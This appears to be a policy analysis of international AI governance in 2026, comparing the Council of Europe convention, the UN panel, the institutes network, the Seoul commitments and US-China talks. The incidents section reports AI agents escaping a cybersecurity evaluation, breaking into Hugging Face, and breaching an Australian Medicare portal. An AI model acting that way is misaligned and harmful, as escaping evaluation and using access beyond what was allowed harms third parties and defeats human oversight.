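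| Body or process | Is there a duty? | Is it precise? | Can an organ add rules? | Who checks? | What does a defaulter lose? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | Mostly not | No, but parties can negotiate further treaties | Other parties, through reports, and national oversight bodies | Reputation | 21 signatories, 1 ratification |
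| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Nobody | Nothing | First session held in July, next in May 2027 |
| Network of AI institutes | No | Its test methods can be | No | Nobody | Nothing | New name since December 2025 |
| AI summits and Seoul commitments | Only voluntary company promises | Partly | No | Outside groups, unofficially | Reputation | Next summit in Geneva in 2027 |
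| US-China dialogue | Political promises | Not yet | Only if both governments agree | Each other | The other side's trust | Alert channel agreed in September |

### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council member states (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30).

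The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. This counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the Union is not a member. *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published by the Council in September, reports 21 signatories and mentions no other ratification. If there have been none, the treaty needs four more, at least three of them from Council members. Fifteen of the signatories are members, so enough could still ratify, and one of them, Switzerland, is discussing how to do so.

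The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month that follows a three-month wait. Even if four states ratified this December, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

Published counts of signatures and ratifications disagree. Articles from before May 2026 that reported no ratifications were correct. But *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), as updated in August 2025, listed Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, and said the treaty would enter into force that November. The Dutch database shows only signatures for Britain and Norway, and does not list France. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the European Union's signature.

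### What the convention would require

The convention demands more of governments than the Shanghai agreement does, because each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures on AI in its own country. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

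Most of these duties leave a great deal to each government's discretion. The government decides when testing is appropriate and which tests are enough, and Article 12 requires it to promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate". Fair-minded readers could agree that a government with no risk measures had broken the treaty, but they would struggle to agree about one with weak measures.

Parties to the treaty have the most discretion over private companies, which build nearly all advanced AI. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and may change it at any time. Norway chose to apply the chapters, while Ukraine chose other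 measures. The European Union will apply the chapters through its own AI Act, so the treaty adds little to existing law for companies in the Union.

The exclusions matter even more for safety. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a dangerous model in its own data centre would therefore probably fall outside the treaty. If the model then escaped and attacked a hospital, the exception might apply, but too late for the treaty's preventive duties to help.

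The treaty has modest checks on compliance. Each party must give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If the treaty took effect in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty but cannot impose penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation. A party can leave with about three months' notice.

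The conference cannot tighten the treaty by itself either. An amendment needs the approval of the Council's Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every party, so if all 21 signatories ratified, any one of them could block it. By contrast, the ozone treaty's members could adjust their limits by a two-thirds majority. A separate treaty is more practical, and the preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. Such a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it.

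### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance through Resolution 79/325. Member states adopted it by consensus, which was easy because the panel's reports may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Even so, the United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

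The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The panel presented a preliminary report there, which its 40 experts had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) summarises the report as a warning that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities.

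A scientific panel can help produce binding rules if governments are negotiating some. This panel, like the one Canada and France announced in 2018, has no treaty negotiations to inform, and the statements in Geneva did not suggest that any were close. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the national statements found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Few statements addressed which forum should handle AI risks to peace and security.

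The contributors think access to AI technology is the subject most likely to produce commitments, because it came up in many statements and suits the UN's development work. Such commitments would help poorer countries, but they would not be safety duties unless suppliers attached conditions to access.

The next session is in New York in May 2027. Afterward, the co-chairs are to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, to contribute to a wider UN review of digital policy. A precise common understanding, such as a shared definition of a serious incident, could later become part of a treaty. But the two working groups on "enhanced cooperation" in internet policy had a similar task, and neither could agree on what that term meant.

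### The institutes change their name

Several governments set up AI safety institutes after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. These are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten members formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join.

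The British and American institutes and the international network then dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's new name describes a narrower purpose. Members compare ways of testing models and run joint exercises, while the original network also hoped to build a common understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them.

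That change may do less harm than it seems. Vague rules become precise when technical bodies agree on how to measure things, as they do in aviation before the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts a standard. A reliable test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would help treaty drafters more than another declaration on safety. But the aviation body has a council that can turn technical work into standards, and the institutes' network has no such council.

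The institutes also depend largely on companies' consent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that everything the leading companies had done with the American government was voluntary, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. An executive order in June began a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that process as voluntary, contested and incomplete.

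### What companies promised in Seoul

The summits have produced one text with firm wording, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the commitments, and four more joined later. They include American, European, Middle Eastern, South Korean and Chinese firms. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

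Taken literally, this goes further than any government has gone in an AI treaty. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can rewrite its framework when it likes, and nobody has authority to rule on a breach.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping the Seoul commitments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, nearly a year after the deadline. That is three-fifths of the signatories. xAI published only a draft in time for Paris and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed information on its safety tests. Google rejected the accusation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitment to pause development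 if its safeguards fell short. Such a promise is hardest to keep when competitors continue development, and the Seoul text does not prevent them from doing so.

Parts of the Seoul promises have since become law, though not through the summits. A California act of September 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. Both are examples of hardening, but the California and EU legislatures already had the power to make binding law.

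The summits have moved away from safety rules. The Paris summit focused on investment and inclusion, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India hosted the next one in February 2026, and Switzerland will hold another in Geneva in 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to restart the dialogue.

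In September Bessent proposed a way for the U.S. and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). A few days later Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for this, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

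On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alert channel would resemble the nuclear notification convention if it were a treaty. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold for alerts, neither government can show that the other should have sent a warning.

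After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is loose enough to include a soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice.

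Neither the United States nor China has an institution that could negotiate and carry out exact rules. Asia Society finds that no American body is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. In China, it lists eight state bodies with a stake in the subject, from the internet regulator to the army, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

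### Have the incidents of 2026 moved governments?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and that the government did not learn of it until September.

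Responses so far have been mainly national. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and Australia is considering stricter rules. None of the five processes in the table has adopted a binding rule since July. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, and almost five months have now passed since the break-in.

The alert channel between the United States and China is the closest thing to an international response. Bessent proposed it in September, so the timing fits, but the governments had agreed to talk in May, before either incident. The growing capabilities of the models were probably a bigger reason for the talks. In May, Bessent wanted to keep the models away from non-state groups, a few weeks after Anthropic had restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability.

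Trump has not changed his position either. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

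The break-in also lacked most of what made Chernobyl a persuasive case for treaties. The victim was a company, not a neighbouring state, and courts in the company's own country could deal with the matter. The Medicare breach was closer to Chernobyl because the harm crossed a border and the affected government found out late. But Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor, and states rarely adopt treaties in response to minor harm.

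### The case for a framework convention

Huang has proposed a framework convention for WAICO. The convention would give governments regular meetings, reports and a secretariat before they were ready to accept strict limits in later protocols.

Adding binding rules through a protocol need not cause as much delay as critics fear. States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the ozone convention it supplemented entered into force. The signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention could likewise start drafting a protocol on incident reports now, without waiting for the four more ratifications the convention needs to enter into force.

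The difficulty is choosing the framework. The Council of Europe's convention already exists, but China has not signed it. A state that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with every party's consent. The convention is also based on human rights and democracy, which would make it an awkward fit for China. A UN convention could include every state, but the American government opposes global rules, and the Geneva statements showed little agreement on what the rules should protect. Limiting the rules to a narrower subject, such as having states warn one another of accidents, would avoid much of that disagreement.

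### The case for starting with a few

The opposing argument is that very few states and companies build the most advanced models, so an agreement among them could cover most of the danger. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests is a good precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the text in Moscow in ten days and opened it to other states. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Sedensky, expects the US-China alert mechanism to set a precedent that other countries may follow.

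The ten days came after years of failed talks, though, and the three powers left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere. The three powers could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, but outsiders can detect far less of an AI training run, so a ban on some kinds of training would need more intrusive checks from the beginning.

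Several advocates of US-China talks do not want them to produce binding rules. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) argues for a modest exchange of technical practice on shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks, and would send senior officials and technical experts together to avoid a repeat of 2024.

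The Carnegie Endowment's essay rejects any bargain in which the United States relaxes chip controls for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a wider détente on AI neither realistic nor desirable. Its position is understandable, since China could easily abandon a safety promise after receiving chips that would be hard to take back. But refusing to trade chips also removes the most obvious thing the United States could offer. Washington has meanwhile been tightening the controls, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the threats to the two countries' fragile détente.

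Companies could act faster than governments, but they already tried this in Seoul. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also violate competition law unless a government endorsed it. A company that stops alone loses business to its competitors, so even developers that would accept a limit have reason to want a state to impose it on everyone.

Neither route looks quick for limits on training or releasing models, because the United States rejects global rules and no one has shown how the two leading powers would verify each other's compliance. Starting with two states looks faster for incident warnings, provided that they publish the threshold for a warning, the contact points and a deadline. Other governments could then adopt the same text as a treaty, as they did with the nuclear guidelines after Chernobyl. They would have good reason to join, since Australia would not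 have learned of the incident involving its Medicare portal through a line between Washington and Beijing.
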